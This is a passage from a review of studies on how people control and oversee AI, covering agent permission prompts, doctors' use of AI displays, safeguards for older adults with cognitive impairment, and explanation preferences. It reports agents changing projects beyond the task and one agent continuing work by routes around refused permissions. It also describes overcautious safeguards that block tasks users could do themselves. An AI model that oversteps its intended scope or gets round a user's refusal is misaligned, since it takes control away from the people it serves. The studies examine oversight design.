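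Technical skill doesn't seem to remove this caution. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a screening survey of 64 students, mostly in computer science, in which 42% were comfortable sharing control with an agent, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and only 6% wanted to delegate fully. A quarter had never used an agent, so some were guessing what they would want.

People can also want control without wanting all the work. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports participants' views on system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Only 12.8% of participants wanted no influence over them. The most popular kind of control, chosen by 20.2%, was setting preferences without writing the instructions from scratch. One participant said they wouldn't feel confident about how their changes would affect the answers.

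### How software practitioners answer permission requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents at work which actions they let the agents take and why. They interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

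| What the agent asks for | How practitioners said they respond |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98.1% are more likely to allow it |
| Access with clear limits | 81.3% are more likely to allow it |
| Deleting files | 69.2% are less likely to allow it; 23.4% never would |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% are less likely to allow it |
| Sensitive data | 61.7% would never allow it |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% would never allow it |
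| Full administrator rights | 56.1% would never allow it |

Practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups to recover from mistakes and preferred to do any justified deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how.

Their answers about attention are harder to interpret. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth said this without also saying they read the requests carefully. Some may look only at the file name or the command, which could be sensible if those are the parts that matter.

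The interviews help explain why attention drops. One practitioner stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they tested the agent's code and shipped it without reading it. One third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past decisions shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired or late.

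In the survey, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least a third must have reported both. In the interviews, people felt confident about the results they could inspect but much less sure about how the agents had produced them, which may explain the overlap.

### Agents that stay within their permissions and still do too much

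One practitioner gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document without being asked. Neither agent necessarily broke a rule, because the permission covered where the agent could work, and the user had assumed that the request would limit what it did there.

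A mortgage assistant with permission to email lenders could make the same mistake. If asked to request quotes, it might also tell a lender that the family was ready to proceed. A permission system that checked only whether the assistant could send email would allow this message.

Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One practitioner was using OpenAI's Codex to fix a fault, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do", but couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had meant to set.

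Developers design agents to look for another route when a user denies a request, which is useful when the agent can finish a task without the sensitive file it first asked for. But "deny" can mean two things. An owner who stops the assistant from applying to one lender may dislike that lender or may not want to apply at all. In the second case, applying to a different lender would be a serious breach of trust. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach.

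These are a few people's recollections, without logs to check them against, so we can't tell from them how often agents behave this way. But they show that a system can correctly enforce a permission that doesn't match what the user wanted.

### How different kinds of AI information affect doctors

Sivaraman and colleagues studied how doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in advanced specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated cases from hospital records. Each doctor had an AI display for only three of the cases.

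The displays combined eight kinds of information, such as a patient's unusual features, a risk score, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. The researchers identified eleven ways this information affected the doctors' reasoning, several of which had little to do with accepting or rejecting advice.

For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving them, compared with one of the six who worked without AI. Nine of the 12 prescribed them. Some displays listed diuretics only as an option, so an interface can influence a choice just by showing an option.

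The information an AI shows can also lead people away from its conclusion. One display flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason for caution about giving fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for more evidence, found that the problem had probably resolved, and became more comfortable giving fluids, even though the AI's data favored caution. If researchers had counted only agreement, they would have recorded that the doctors ignored the AI, although its warning had prompted them to check.

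When guidelines already settled a decision, the doctors wanted the AI to do no more than confirm it. In uncertain cases, they wanted what one called "true data", meaning concrete statistics about relevant patients that they could interpret themselves. Some wanted to form their own view before seeing the AI's summary.

Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of this improved treatment, and only five or six doctors saw each case with each display. While thinking aloud, doctors often said they agreed with the AI but that it hadn't influenced them. The researchers accepted these statements, though people aren't always aware of what has influenced them.

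### What clinicians needed but couldn't describe

Asking people what explanation they want can fail if they have never used the system. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. They interviewed the developers, attended their meetings and spent 73 hours watching clinicians at work. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants, seeing its estimate only after they had decided on further treatment.

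The developers first asked the clinicians what they would need to trust the system, and got no useful answer. They then showed the clinicians its risk estimates without explanation. For the second infant, the system estimated a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked to see what the system had "seen" in the video.

The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same sign. This gave the developers the idea for a graph that showed the estimated risk for each five seconds of video. When the third infant's estimated risk rose near the end of the video, the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which they judged harmless by itself.

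The most informative case was the eighth infant, for whom the system estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

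Sporsem and colleagues connect the graph with Miller's evaluative AI because the graph helped clinicians test their own judgement. But it came with an overall score, which makes it closer to a recommendation that experts can check. It also showed when the estimate rose but not why. The clinicians themselves inferred that the clenched fist was the reason, and the system may have responded to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians think the system reasons as they do and give it too much weight.

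The study shows that these clinicians found the graph useful, but not that it made their assessments more accurate. Two of the four authors were also informants, and one may benefit financially if the system reaches the market. The practical lesson is more reliable, because the developers had expected to need technical explanations and learned that they didn't only by watching people work.

### When a safeguard gives the decision to someone else

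Protective features are easiest to justify for people who have trouble judging advice. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment who used AI for health questions, reminders, memory exercises or company. They interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from doctors or relatives. The impairment was mild in 22 people, moderate in 12 and severe in 11.

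They found five kinds of safeguard, each of which helped in some situations and got in the way in others.

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Limited answers | A man trusted a system more because it wouldn't diagnose his dizziness | Another wanted a general idea and kept being told to see a doctor |
| Family involvement | A man's daughter read the advice and told him what to do | Another couldn't change a reminder time without a second person's face scan |
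| Questions before answers | A man worked out where he had left his medicine | Another was too tired to continue and lost interest in the app |
| Limits on chatting | A man who had chatted heavily with AI said he no longer had a problem | Another wanted to keep talking because it was easier than talking to people |
| Warnings and privacy notices | A woman stopped an action that the system said her family should handle | A man felt uneasy because he didn't understand what "recorded" meant |

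Even the examples that helped can have drawbacks. The daughter made the decision for her father, and the woman who stopped said she hadn't fully understood the warning.

People with mild impairment objected most to losing decisions they could still make. The man who had trusted the cautious answer about his dizziness resented having to consult his family about other matters. He said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The man who needed a face scan wanted to chat and get information like anyone else, and said that so much care made him "suffocate". A woman found that extra steps, restrictions and involving other people made it harder to do tasks she could have done alone.

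Doctors and relatives judged the same features differently. They valued control over risk and having someone accountable, and one doctor was glad when a system showed uncertainty. Both views can be reasonable. But a rule that treats a reminder time like a change of medication puts the relatives' concern first even when little is at stake, which is paternalistic if the user hasn't agreed to it.

Few complaints concerned people with severe impairment, but that doesn't show that the safeguards suited them. Relatives often chose the options and told the person what to do next. The person may have been content, may have adapted, or may have been unable to object. Meng and colleagues did not treat caregivers' accounts as evidence of what patients felt. They warn that caregivers may rate a design more highly because it leaves the patient less involved.

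One man with moderate impairment said limited information would have made him angry before his illness progressed, but was now "just right for me". His answer supports adjusting safeguards over time. People with mild impairment can also say which decisions they would want their family to check later, so those checks would be based on their own consent.

### Why people want to see the reasoning

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to compare three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One couldn't explain itself. The other two explained themselves accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other like a thoughtful, informed person. 86.6% of participants said they could imagine preferring the humanlike system in at least one situation. A statistically significant majority preferred it in 5 of 16 tasks, including advice on moral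 dilemmas and decisions about bail.

The participants also considered two life-or-death uses of AI, controlling a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash and allocating kidneys for transplant. More than half rated it essential or very desirable to have truthful explanations, easily understood explanations and the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning.

Their written reasons call for different designs:

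- **To correct it.** One participant wanted to see the basis of a medical diagnosis in order to correct a wrong assumption. This requires a dependency disclosure that the user can edit.
- **To detect hidden influences.** Another worried that sponsors might affect product recommendations. Only a faithful explanation would reveal this.
- **To explain it to others.** Some had to justify decisions to clients, colleagues or parents. A sound argument might be enough for them, even if it wasn't how the AI reached its answer.
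- **To learn.** Several wanted to understand the steps so that they could follow the process themselves.
- **To feel able to accept it.** One said that seeing humanlike reasoning on a medical matter made them "more likely to accept" what the AI decided.

The last reason is risky if the answer is wrong. Another participant wanted to see the reasoning when they were sceptical and expected it to strengthen their confidence, but a useful explanation should sometimes weaken it.

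The survey is better evidence that people want truthful explanations than that they want AI to think like them. Many respondents said they just wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer, which the unfamiliar system would also have told them. Describing that system as "foreign" and the other as resembling a thoughtful person may also have influenced their choice.

### Where stated wishes and behaviour differ

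People who ask for explanations don't necessarily read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often didn't read the AI's explanations in detail. Among the practitioners, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. When people do read the reasons, the effect may not be the one they wanted. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning increased agreement with an AI that lacked the most important information.

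How much people like an explanation is also a poor measure of its quality. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) analysed people's written reasons for preferring some explanations to others. In 19.3% of the responses, the reason was that the explanation mentioned a factor the person already considered important or unnecessary. Someone choosing this way could prefer a false explanation to a true one because it matched their beliefs.

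The gap between what people say and what they do is widest for permissions. Nearly half the practitioners said they read requests carefully, yet most of the professional testers in Anthropic's trial approved a plainly dangerous command. In Yan's experiment, most people set standing rules that told the assistant to ask first, then approved most of the unwanted actions it asked about. The practitioners weren't the people tested, and the tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the practitioners misreported what they do. Salerno and colleagues' volunteers may also have been unusually interested in permissions.

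Many practitioners asked for kinds of control that don't depend on answering prompts. A lasting record of what the agent had done was wanted by 57.9%, and 56.1% wanted finer limits on what it could do or use. One wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time. Someone who clicks through prompts may therefore still want control, including firmer limits.
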